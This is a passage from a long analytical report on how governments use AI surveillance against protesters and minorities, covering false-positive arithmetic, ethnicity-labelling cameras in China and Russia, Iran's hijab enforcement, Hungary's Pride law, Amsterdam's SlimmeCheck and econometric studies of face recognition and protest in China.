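where *p* is the base rate, meaning the share of the population that belongs to the group sought, *s* is the share of real targets that the system catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless people that it flags.

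### How far the arithmetic goes

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. More computing power can't make dissidents more common, but a better model could lower *f*. If the system wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, it would produce about ten false flags instead of 10,000, and half the people on the list would be real targets. As a rule of thumb, false flags outnumber true ones when the false-positive rate is higher than the base rate.

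The result also depends on whom the police scan. Suppose they scan only the 1,000 members of some protest chat groups, 100 of whom intend to travel to the demonstration. The original 99% system would then be right about more than nine in ten of the people it flagged.

| Who is scanned | Targets caught | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Flagged people who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
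| 1,000,000 people, 10 targets | 99% | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 people, 10 targets | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 people, 10 targets | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 1,000 chat members, 100 targets | 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |

The third row shows why the dilemma remains. If officials reach the lower error rate only by raising the threshold, they will probably miss some of the ten targets. A better model reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

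There is no public evidence that any system for predicting dissent comes close to one error in 100,000. Sania and colleagues found no published results even from IJOP's pilot. The police themselves may not know the error rate. If they detain a woman on her way to a protest, she cannot prove that she would have turned back, so they cannot learn whether the flag was false.

Police can also treat the scores as a ranking and start at the top, rather than arrest everyone on the list. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for sorting leads like this. China's grid workers could do some of the checking. A population of one million would have about 3,200 of them, so 10,010 flags would mean roughly three visits per worker. They could manage that once a year, but not every day. The Xinjiang official who admitted to faking his checks said that he and his colleagues could never have finished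 if they had taken every check seriously.

Finally, a government may not mind the false positives. Detaining everyone flagged in the original example would mean locking up about 1,000 harmless people for each real threat. A ruler who cares only about staying in power would accept this if he thought missing one opponent was worse for him than 1,000 wrongful detentions. Officials in Xinjiang seem to have reasoned this way in 2017. Human Rights Watch quotes documents from that year instructing them that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness helps spread fear, since nobody knows when they are safe.

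The Chinese embassy in London defended the measures by pointing to three years without a terrorist incident in Xinjiang. Even if true, this is weak evidence that the flags were accurate, because detaining a large part of the population at random might also prevent attacks. The policy was possible because the people it harmed had no courts or elections through which to resist it. Each mistake would do much more damage to a government that depends on the goodwill of the people it scans, so the calibration dilemma constrains such a government more tightly.

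### When people adapt

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that once the police rely on a keyword or a travel pattern, people learn to avoid it. They write in code, leave their phones at home or meet in person. A model trained on past dissidents then searches for habits that current dissidents have dropped. Engineers call this problem concept drift.

This argument is more convincing for some signals than for others. People can easily invent new slang, but they cannot change their relatives, year of birth or record of past arrests, and IJOP and Sfera make heavy use of such facts. Simple rules are also easy to update. When people move to a new messaging app, an official can add it to the list of suspicious apps without retraining a model.

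Trying to evade surveillance can itself get a person flagged. The Aksu List includes people whom officials detained for going "off grid", for example by repeatedly switching off their phones. By flagging this behavior, the authorities catch some of the people who have adapted to avoid surveillance, but they also get more false positives, such as people whose phones have bad batteries.

Police also learn. Sinha writes that the Delhi force reacted clumsily in July, shutting down mobile networks after crowds had gathered, but drew up lists in advance in October. The Pioneer reports that the authorities blocked mobile internet in October too, so they added new methods to the old ones. The October protesters spent the day trying to find out where to meet.

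A government may be content with how people adapt. If residents of Xinjiang avoid a flag by deleting WhatsApp or stopping calls to relatives abroad, the model loses a signal, but the state gets the behaviour it wanted. Ms T's sister told Human Rights Watch that she has had no direct contact with her family there since the detention.

### China's health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian cite China's pandemic health codes as a threshold that affected almost everyone. The codes rated each person's risk of infection green, yellow or red. A red code could confine someone to their home, and many people never received a clear explanation or had a workable way to appeal. Some errors were technical. In March 2020, the Chinese outlet Jiemian News reported that faulty phone location data had sent users into quarantine.

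In the paper, the health codes are an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people are angry and then abruptly loosens it. Beijing lifted most of its covid restrictions on 7 December 2022, shortly after the White Paper protests. The sequence fits the theory, but economic strain may also have contributed to the decision. The codes measured exposure to a virus, so their failure is only indirect evidence about systems designed to detect dissent.

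In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly gave red health codes to depositors who could not get their money out of several rural banks. The red codes had more to do with political control than with public health, since officials changed them remotely before the depositors could travel to protest.

Officials seem to have bypassed the calculation and set the red codes by hand, for people whose names they presumably already had from the banks. Anastasopoulos and Lian instead describe this as officials manipulating a threshold for political convenience. Each red code was a false positive for infection, but the codes were probably quite accurate at picking out people with a reason to protest. The calibration dilemma was no obstacle because officials didn't have to search a population for rare opponents.

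Despite the red codes, depositors gathered to demand their savings, and in July 2022 the Guardian reported that one of their protests had ended in violence.

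## How systems single out ethnic, religious and sexual minorities

The officials in Henan wanted to stop particular people they had already identified. Officials can also look for anyone who belongs to a group, whatever that person has done.

Surveillance can treat a group differently in three ways. Some software has an explicit label for the group, so that a camera system records "Uyghur" beside a face. Other software relies on a proxy, a trait that tends to go with membership in the group, such as language, dress or home district. Sometimes the software treats everyone alike, but the police install much more of it where the group lives.

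Explicit labels are the easiest for outsiders to find because they appear in manuals and contracts. Proxies leave no such trace, and heavier deployment can be seen only by comparing one place with another.

### Cameras with an ethnicity label

In 2019 IPVM, an American research firm that reviews security equipment, found a camera on Hikvision's Chinese website that could sort passers-by by sex, skin colour and ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han". Hikvision promised at least 90% accuracy. The page had been online for seven months, and the company deleted it soon after IPVM asked about it.

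A camera system can label people by ethnicity without identifying them. Developers typically train a neural network on faces that people have sorted by ethnicity, until it can predict the group of a new face. The system stores the prediction with the picture. An officer can then search for every face with that label, or get an alert when one appears.

Camera makers helped write a 2017 Chinese surveillance standard that includes an ethnicity field, according to Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu*. In evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, Healy (2021) described a Chinese police standard under which systems would score from 0 to 100 how likely a person was to belong to a certain ethnic group. These features were officially only "recommended", but a supplier of the standards advised treating them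 as mandatory. The standards don't name the group, but Healy infers that it is Uyghurs, partly because police have explicitly requested Uyghur detection in some tenders.

Hikvision has repeatedly said that it dropped its minority recognition function. It said so to a Danish newspaper, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*, and again in July 2022. That December, a county government on the southern island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). Bitter Winter, a magazine on religious freedom, quotes the options for the ethnicity label as "unknown, non-minority, Uyghur". In October 2023, IPVM found a live Hikvision programming guide that still listed an "ethnic minority"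 check, which the company then deleted too, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*. These documents are good evidence that Hikvision kept offering the function, but they don't show how often police have used it.

The labels may also be wrong much of the time. Draft government guidelines from 2017 required an accuracy of only 70%, and IPVM expected serious errors because the software relies on subtle and unreliable differences between faces. As with other rare targets, even a more accurate camera could mostly label the wrong people where Uyghurs are few. In a town of 100,000 people, 100 of them Uyghurs, a camera that correctly classified 90% of each group would label 90 Uyghurs correctly and 9,990 other people wrongly, so fewer than one in 100 of the people it labelled "Uyghur" would be Uyghurs. In Xinjiang, where Uyghurs are about 45% of the population, almost nine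 in ten would be, but the label would be much less useful to police there because it fits nearly half the population.

### Six "types" in St Petersburg

Russian officials have bought similar software. In February 2025 the head of St Petersburg's committee on interethnic relations announced "ethnic recognition" for street cameras. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that he wanted to prevent "ethnic enclaves" and "social tension", and that the city had paid 38.4 million roubles (about $434,000) for the licence. Rights advocates warned that the cameras would encourage xenophobia. Meduza's *Officials in St. Petersburg are about to equip surveillance cameras* (2025) raised doubts about how the system would work.

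The original plan covered 8,000 cameras. At a later budget hearing, another city official, Igor Nikonov, said about 50,000 were already in operation, according to The Insider's *St. Petersburg rolls out cameras allegedly capable of recognizing the “ethnic affiliation”*. That would be almost half of the 102,000 cameras that the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, gives for the city. Nikonov described six types of face, including Caucasian (meaning people from the Caucasus), Central Asian and East Asian. Police use the counts to see where a group is gathering and to find overcrowded flats where many migrants are registered.

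The city had published no results when Nikonov spoke, and officials defending a budget have a reason to say that a system they bought works. The EUAA took its figure for the ethnicity cameras from The Insider, so the figure is not independent confirmation of the claim.

Counting a crowd requires less accuracy than identifying one person, since a busy district can still look busy after many individual mistakes. But a face doesn't show citizenship, so a camera system used to count "migrants" would presumably include a woman from Dagestan, in the Russian part of the Caucasus, even though she is a Russian citizen.

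Several suppliers could have provided the software. IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* names four Russian companies that sold face recognition to the government and offered ethnicity analysis. One withdrew the feature after journalists asked about it, because it conflicted with the company's ethical standards.

### Fasting students and minority languages

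A system can identify Muslims without a data field for religion by using fasting as a proxy. *Hikvision Wins Project Requiring Ramadan Alerts Against Minorities*, by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, reproduces part of a procurement document from Fujian province. The document calls for Hikvision to provide alerts about students at Minjiang College during the "fasting month". A college might not need cameras to detect fasting if students pay for lunch with a card.

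Systems that identify minorities by their conduct put more direct pressure on expressed diversity than systems that label them by appearance, because people can escape detection by giving up the practice being monitored. A Uyghur student cannot change how a camera labels her face, but she can avoid a fasting alert if she gives up her fast.

Language can also single out a minority, because anyone who monitors posts in Uyghur will mostly be monitoring Uyghurs. Chinese companies have done little of this so far because the market is small, according to *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans, and not all of them use their group's language. With so few potential users for an expensive model, commercial systems, including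 DeepSeek's, handle these languages poorly. Millions of people can still write posts that censorship software built for Chinese cannot filter.

The Chinese state is paying researchers to develop large language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The education ministry set up a laboratory for this work at Minzu University in Beijing in 2023. Its researchers collect text, pictures, emoticons and videos, and try to detect what people are discussing and the feelings they express about it. They want to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would warn officials early and help them decide what to do. According to the laboratory's website, people with "ulterior motives" spread false information online to damage ethnic unity.

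Ryan and colleagues conclude that the government is developing such monitoring and "in some cases already testing" it. Most of the examples they give are at an earlier stage or have another declared purpose:

| Project | What Ryan and colleagues document |
|---|---|
| Opinion platform in four languages, Minzu University | State-funded research, with the platform as a goal |
| Tracking of Tibetan and Mongolian online topics, a second centre at Minzu University | Funded research projects |
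| Tibetan language models in Lhasa | City programme announced in June 2025, partly for "long-term stability" |
| Tibetan model on Huawei chips, China Mobile's Tibet branch | Purchase notice from September 2025 |
| Speech recognition and translation in seven languages, a state translation bureau | Software built in 2019 and 2020, presented as an aid to communication |
| Uyghur translation app, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Launched in 2021 for schools and universities |

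The working products in this table are translation tools. Such software could help a censor, but its existence does not show that a censor uses it. Earlier work by Zhang Huaping, a computer scientist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, is closer to operational use. According to Ryan and colleagues, he developed opinion analysis and minority-language processing to support the crackdown in Xinjiang, and has since turned to languages spoken abroad. The Minzu laboratory also aims to cover countries in China's Belt and Road programme of foreign investment, so Uyghur speakers in Central Asia could come under the same monitoring.

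### More cameras around mosques

Ordinary face recognition can burden one group because of where it is installed. At a mosque entrance, software that may be the same as in a Shanghai office block produces a list of who prays and how often. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series* describes Hikvision networks in and around internment camps, schools and mosques in Xinjiang. The organization campaigns for sanctions on Hikvision, but IPVM has also documented the surveillance of mosques and camps, in part from Hikvision's own papers. In 2018 IPVM reported that Hikvision had won a contract to put face recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques in a single county.

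Heavy camera deployment can also produce the evidence that seems to justify it. If two districts have the same number of people with unpaid fines, but one has ten times as many cameras, police will find more offenders there. The records will then make that district look more troublesome, which is a reason to install more cameras.

Ryan and colleagues add a less convincing example, an AI-equipped satellite launched to serve Xinjiang that can analyse pictures on board. It circles the Earth about 15 times a day, and its known use is traffic monitoring, though its developers list security, farming and tourism among its purposes. They argue that such satellites could in principle watch sensitive sites and people's movements. This is a reasonable concern about the future, but not a documented case of repression.

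### Iran's cameras and the headscarf

The Iranian state uses cameras to single out women who reject its version of religious dress, although women are not a minority in Iran. In April 2023, the police announced that they would use cameras in streets and on roads to identify unveiled women. Much of the enforcement involved cars. A camera reads the number plate, and the police send a text message to the registered owner, who may be the woman's father or husband.

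Amnesty International published police figures for the first two months. Police had sent almost a million warnings and more than 133,000 orders to take a car off the road temporarily. They had confiscated 2,000 cars, about one for every 500 warnings, and referred 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. Software made it easy to detect women and send warnings, but seizing a car still required officers and a place to store it.

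The system also relied on informers. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described Nazer, a mobile app that let approved members of the public report vehicles carrying unveiled women. The mission also reported the use of drones, and of face recognition software at the entrance to a university in Tehran. A woman who received a text message could not easily tell whether a camera had detected her or another driver had reported her.

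Anastasopoulos and Lian stress that many women kept defying the rule. Parliament passed a much harsher hijab law, but Iran's national security council held it back in December 2024 amid fears of new protests. By 2025 uncovered hair had become a common sight in Tehran. Some women lost the use of their cars for their defiance, universities suspended students, and the authorities closed cafés that served unveiled customers. Some women surely covered their hair to avoid these penalties, though nobody knows how many. But the cameras did not restore the public uniformity the government wanted, even though women knew the state could see them.

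### Hungary's Pride law

The Hungarian government tried to use face recognition against a sexual minority. Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) reports that Viktor Orbán's government had been cutting back LGBTQ+ rights since 2020. A 2021 law banned the "portrayal or promotion" of homosexuality to children, and in March 2025 parliament extended the ban to public gatherings. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, notes that parliament changed three laws within 24 hours, without public debate, and that the changes took effect on 15 April.

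The changes let police ban Pride marches and made attending a banned march an infraction, the lowest class of offence. CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly* explains that police could previously use face recognition for infractions only if the penalty included detention, but the amendment extended it to all infractions. Police could therefore have a photograph of a marcher compared with the state's register of identity photographs. The fine was up to 200,000 forints, about €500. According to the official text in the Nemzeti Jogszabálytár, Hungary's database of laws, offenders could not work off the fine through community service, and the state would spend the money on child protection.

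Parliament also changed the constitution so that a child's right to "protection and moral development" overrides every other right except the right to life. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, objected in a submission to the United Nations that the change removed any test of whether a restriction was proportionate.

The law made it an offence to attend the march, and heterosexual and gay marchers risked the same fine. Enforcing it therefore did not require software that recognises sexual orientation.

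About 250,000 people nevertheless joined Budapest Pride in June 2025, far more than in any earlier year. The police did not stop them and later announced that they would not pursue participants. The ban probably led many people to attend, and the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had declared the march a municipal event. The turnout is good evidence that the threat failed in Budapest that day. It is weaker evidence about people who needed to hide their orientation from an employer or family, because they may have stayed at home.

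The authorities then pursued organisers. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that around 10,000 people marched in the southern city of Pécs in October 2025. Later that month, police questioned the organiser, Géza Buzás-Hábel, as a suspect in an offence that carries up to a year in prison. In December, police recommended charges against Karácsony. Both men had acted openly, so police did not need face recognition to identify them.

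Orbán lost power in 2026. In April the EU's highest court had ruled that the ban on portraying homosexuality to minors broke EU law, and that year's Budapest Pride took place without restrictions. But the assembly ban and the wider face recognition rule were both still in force shortly before the march, as HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported. Six civil society groups asked parliament to repeal the ban, restore the earlier face recognition law, and then consult the public about which offences are serious enough to justify face recognition. The groups believed the wider rule was meant to deter people from attending Pride, according to XpatLoop's *NGOs Call for Repeal of Laws that Prevent Pride Parades in Hungary* (2026).

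On 13 October 2026 parliament repealed the "portrayal or promotion" provisions. Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, reports that the authorities had dropped the proceedings against organisers. Before the vote, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) called the reform an important but unfinished step. It is unclear whether the wider face recognition power was also repealed. Since that power covers every infraction, it could outlast the Pride ban and be used against people who litter, or against the next group whose gatherings a government bans.

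### SlimmeCheck in Amsterdam

Group bias can also appear when officials are trying to avoid it. Amsterdam built SlimmeCheck ("Smart Check") to decide which welfare applications to check more closely for errors or fraud. The city had good reason to be careful, because in an earlier national scandal the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and families with a migration background suffered disproportionately.

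MIT Technology Review, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project in 2025. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and past benefits. Its developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on earlier investigations by the city's caseworkers, so it could learn the caseworkers' prejudices as well as learn from their experience.

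The developers then compared how often the model wrongly flagged honest applicants from different groups. If the model flags 300 of 1,000 honest applicants in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another, its false-positive rates are 30% and 20%. Honest people in the first group are then 50% more likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the model was not given their group membership. SlimmeCheck's first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. After the developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data, the gap largely closed in tests.

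The city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it. A correction that works on old files may fail in use because new applicants can differ from the people in those files.

Amsterdam's developers tested their system for bias, disclosed the results and stopped the project. The city could stop only because it had measured the errors. The buyers of Hikvision's cameras, by contrast, ordered a feature meant to treat groups differently.

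### What has happened to group life in Xinjiang

No government has aimed more surveillance at one group than China has in Xinjiang. Group life there has changed a great deal, as we would expect if the larger claim is right.

In *Cultural erasure* (2020), Ruser, Leibold and colleagues at ASPI compared satellite pictures of 533 mosques in Xinjiang from before and after 2017. They estimated that the authorities had damaged or destroyed about 16,000 mosques, 65% of the region's total, including around 8,500 that were completely demolished. The Chinese government answered that it had repaired or replaced unsafe buildings. Repairs could explain some altered domes, but hardly the thousands of sites where nothing was rebuilt. The pictures cannot show how many people still pray, in a mosque or at home.

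Most of the evidence on language comes from policy. In 2017 the education department in Hotan, a largely Uyghur prefecture, ordered schools to stop using Uyghur in teaching and on their premises. United Nations experts warned in 2023 that state boarding schools across Xinjiang were teaching almost entirely in Mandarin and separating children from their families. A count of pupils still taught in Uyghur would be better evidence, but no reliable public count seems to exist.

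According to official statistics, Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half, from 15.9 per 1,000 people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, while the national rate fell by about a sixth. The UN human rights office (2022) also cited 243 sterilisations per 100,000 inhabitants in Xinjiang in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole. These are among the strongest figures on group life because the government collected them itself.

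Restrictions on movement are harder to quantify. Officials in Xinjiang began recalling passports in 2016, and checkpoints limited travel within the region. Human Rights Watch found that by early 2025 the authorities were letting some Uyghurs visit relatives abroad, but only with permission, for a set period and if they avoided activists.

### The government's justification and the ethnic unity law

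The Chinese government presents its policies in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism and religious extremism. Its 2019 white paper on the subject cites the 2009 riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, which killed 197 people by the official count, and later bombings and knife attacks. It describes the camps as vocational training centres that teach Mandarin, law and job skills. Officials announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had "graduated".

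The attacks were real, and any government would have tried to prevent more, but they do not explain why officials detained people for phone calls from abroad or for their relatives' behaviour. The government says that since 2017 it has merely applied the same limits on births to every ethnic group, having previously allowed minorities more children. It also points out that the Uyghur population grew from about 10 million in 2010 to 11.6 million in 2020. That growth is compatible with the fall in births, since most of that decade came before 2017. Equal limits can also have unequal effects if officials enforce them far more harshly in one region.

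China made assimilation national law when the National People's Congress adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026. The law, which took effect on 1 July, promotes Mandarin from preschool onwards, directs parents to raise their children to love the Communist Party, and encourages ethnically mixed neighbourhoods. It also threatens people and organisations abroad with legal consequences for undermining ethnic unity. The government describes this as building a shared national community. Minority languages keep some formal protection, but schools and officials must put Mandarin first.

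### Why the share of AI is hard to isolate

The effect of AI surveillance in Xinjiang is hard to separate from the effects of other policies introduced at about the same time. A new party secretary, Chen Quanguo, arrived in August 2016, and within about a year the region had the IJOP surveillance system, mass internment, stricter birth control and new rules for schools. More than a million officials visited or stayed with local families. The state had also long been settling Han Chinese in the region, and it moved Uyghur workers to jobs elsewhere. To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would need counties that got the cameras without the internment camps, or the reverse, but heavily Uyghur counties tended to get more of both.

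Comparisons with other Chinese regions suggest that a state can reduce religious and linguistic diversity without a system like IJOP. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that officials had closed or altered many mosques in Ningxia and Gansu, home to many Hui Muslims, under a policy of "consolidation". Neither region had mass internment on Xinjiang's scale. In Inner Mongolia in 2020, the authorities needed only an order to schools to replace Mongolian with Mandarin in three subjects, despite large protests.

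AI probably contributed most to controlling movement, because a checkpoint that compares faces with a list in seconds can stop far more people than an officer with a paper file. It contributed much less directly to the fall in births, since doctors carried out the sterilisations. But software helped to fill the camps, and the threat of internment helped officials enforce the birth limits. Zenz (2020) analysed the Karakax List, a leaked spreadsheet about detainees from one county, and found that having too many children was the most common reason given for internment. Local officials could have found those children without AI by checking the household register, as they had done for decades.

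## Whether face recognition reduces protest

In Xinjiang, the cameras and the camps arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Police elsewhere in China bought face recognition at different times and in different amounts, so researchers can compare places that had a lot of it with places that had little. The best of these comparisons suggests that face recognition reduces protest in China, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

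### Police buy after unrest

Comparing the number of protests in places with more and less face recognition can hide a real effect or suggest a false one. Police may buy more equipment after a riot, so the most restive places could have the most face recognition even if it reduces protest. Calmer months also tend to follow an unusually bad spell, so police who buy the software after a riot may credit it for a decline that would have happened anyway.

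Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tried to get around this problem. Their record of unrest covers 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. Only about a quarter were protests in the ordinary sense. The rest were public demands, such as calls for aid or policy changes, and threats, for example to boycott.

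To measure purchases, the researchers searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those with companies that make face recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, most of the province's population.

The economists compared prefectures, which are administrative areas usually made up of a city and its surrounding counties. They measured changes in standard deviations, which describe how widely a quantity varies around its average. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, police purchases of AI were about 0.20 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Based on the spread in their data, about 18 extra events were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts, on top of an average of 1.7.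 Purchases of high-resolution cameras responded about twice as strongly. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to unrest more than preparing for it.

Chinese local governments also seem to care more about how people protest than why. Their spending on digital surveillance rises after many protests, and significantly more if the protests were violent, but the protesters' demands make no significant difference. We would expect this from officials whose superiors grade them on disorder.

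### Using the weather as a test

To test whether the purchases reduce protest, the economists needed a cause of unrest unrelated to local policy, and they used the weather. Suppose people in two cities are equally angry about the same thing, but a storm keeps them indoors in one city while a crowd gathers in the other. The police didn't cause that difference. If good protest weather adds less unrest in cities whose police have more face recognition, the software is probably preventing some protest.

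Beraja and colleagues fed 18 weather measurements and their combinations into LASSO, a statistical procedure that keeps only the variables that help predict an outcome. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly. It mattered mainly on days with unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because on other days there was no protest for the weather to encourage or prevent. Thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere was among the best predictors.

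They then estimated an equation of this form:

*U* = *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*W* + *b*₃(*W* × *A*) + other terms

*U* is the amount of unrest in a prefecture in one quarter, *A* is the stock of police AI the prefecture had bought by the previous quarter, and *W* is how favourable the weather was to unrest. The other terms remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affected the whole country at once. *b*₂ is the effect of the weather on unrest where the stock of AI is average, and *b*₃ is how much that effect changes when the stock is one standard deviation larger.

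The economists repeated the analysis with other quantities in place of police AI. Each range below covers four versions of the estimate, with different controls for income, population and government revenue.

| Quantity in place of *A* | Effect of favourable weather (*b*₂) | Change in that effect (*b*₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 to 0.95 | −0.23 to −0.27 |
| Police AI and cameras together | 0.91 to 0.94 | −0.57 to −0.66 |
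| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.04 to −0.05 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 |

In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest led to about 17 extra events. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, the same weather led to about 13, a quarter fewer. The numbers would be far smaller in most prefectures. The average was only 2.4 events per quarter, so a few prefectures must account for much of the unrest, and the estimates may depend heavily on them.

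The third row is a placebo test, which repeats an analysis with something that should have no effect. Hospitals, schools and state banks also buy face recognition. If their purchases had reduced unrest too, the real cause might have been good local government or a general taste for new technology. The estimated effect of their purchases was about a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. These bodies also bought increasing amounts of AI during the period, so the test counts against the idea that unrest was simply becoming less responsive to the weather everywhere.

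Beraja and colleagues also tested other explanations. Ambitious officials might both buy AI and suppress protest by other means, so they estimated each city leader's chances of promotion from age, rank and time in office. Cities whose leaders had better prospects were not noticeably calmer when the weather favoured protest. The main result was also almost unchanged when they accounted for past police hiring.

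### How far to trust the result

Two of the four estimates for police AI are statistically significant at the usual level, meaning that a result this large would occur less than one time in 20 if AI made no difference. The other two meet only a looser standard of one time in ten. Their margins of error run from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. They also overlap with the margins for the placebo test, so the contrast between police and non-police AI is less sharp than it looks in the table.

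Police AI, unlike the weather, was not distributed at random. A prefecture that bought a lot of it may also have recruited more informers in the same years, or put more pressure on local newspapers. Pressure on newspapers is a particular problem because the unrest data come from news reports. If a city with a lot of police AI also kept a quarter of its protests out of the press, the measured effect of the weather there would shrink by a quarter, even if police had prevented no protests.

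The economists answer that Chinese censors generally didn't target news of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster that the American government funds. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats, although censors should care more about some of these than others. These are good reasons to doubt that censorship explains everything, but the underlying data remain rough. In *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues extracted protests from GDELT for six European countries and warn that the size of such a database can make it look more reliable than it is. That problem is unlikely to be smaller in China, which lacks a free press.

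The usual limits of procurement records apply too, and some of the contracts may be for ordinary cameras, which companies such as Hikvision also sell.

Finally, the study measures how strongly unrest responds to favourable weather, which is different from how much unrest there is. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as others, and those with more of both AI and cameras had more. Neither comparison gives the effect of the technology, because police buy it where they expect trouble. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the economists acknowledge that they cannot estimate the effect on unrest directly, so nobody can use the paper to work out how many protests face recognition has prevented in China. Martin Beraja told MIT News that the results suggest the technology is effective, but the economists caution in the paper against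 concluding that AI is yet the main source of China's political stability.

### Cameras without face recognition

In the same study, having more cameras did not measurably weaken the effect of protest weather unless the police had also bought AI. Where police had both more cameras and AI, the effect fell by more than half.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026) offers an explanation. The study used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China, much as Sheng and colleagues did for their 16 cities. It compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests and with records of which cities had bought face recognition.

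Cities with more face recognition had markedly fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable relationship with the number of protests in a city. At street level, there were fewer protests within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots. There were signs that protests had moved from there to areas 200 to 400 metres away, and there was no effect beyond that.

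The study's explanation is that visible cameras make people careful about where they stand, while face recognition lets police identify organisers and stop them before a crowd forms. Workers who want to protest outside an office with cameras can go round the corner, but if police have already questioned the organiser, the protest may not happen at all.

The citywide result is an association and doesn't show that face recognition caused the difference. Cities that buy a lot of it may also have more money, more police or stricter censors. But police tend to buy it after unrest, so cities with more face recognition should have more protests. The study finds fewer, which makes its result somewhat more persuasive. The street-level result has a similar weakness, since authorities put many cameras around government buildings, which also have guards.

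Still, two studies using different protest data both found that cameras do little to reduce a city's protests without software that identifies people. This is another reason not to judge a government's control by counting cameras. The finding also fits the cases from Moscow and Delhi, where police stopped people on the way to a protest because officers already had their names.

### Fewer recruits and more software

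Face recognition also changed police hiring. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Departments need staff to read the alerts, but fewer officers to patrol. This is some of the best evidence that AI saves a government labour. It also suggests that police took the systems seriously, because a chief who bought software only to impress his superiors would have had no reason to change whom he hired.

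The economists also looked at firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture that had recently had more unrest than usual. They call these contracts politically motivated, although they acknowledge that they cannot observe the motive. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The firms were also more likely to start exporting.

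Any government contract might help a young company, so the economists compared these firms with others that had won contracts from non-security agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. The firms with police contracts still produced between four and ten more products, depending on the method, though one of the six estimates was too uncertain to rule out there being no difference. The police contracts may have helped more because police have enormous collections of face images, and companies can use what they learn from those images in other products.

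Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because unrest leads to contracts, contracts lead to better software, and better software makes the next round of unrest easier to control. There is some evidence for each step, but the evidence that better software reduces unrest is the weakest. A count of products is also a poor measure of their quality. The study covers only face recognition firms, so it cannot show whether they drew engineers away from more useful work in other fields.

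### Rising and falling protest counts

The best-known count of protests in China rose for several years. If face recognition holds protest back, we might instead expect protests to become rarer as police buy more of it. The count comes from the China Dissent Monitor, which the American democracy organisation Freedom House has run since June 2022. It records protests and other acts of dissent found in news reports, civil society groups' reports and Chinese social media, partly using machine learning.

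| Period | Events | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 5,343 | +44% |
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

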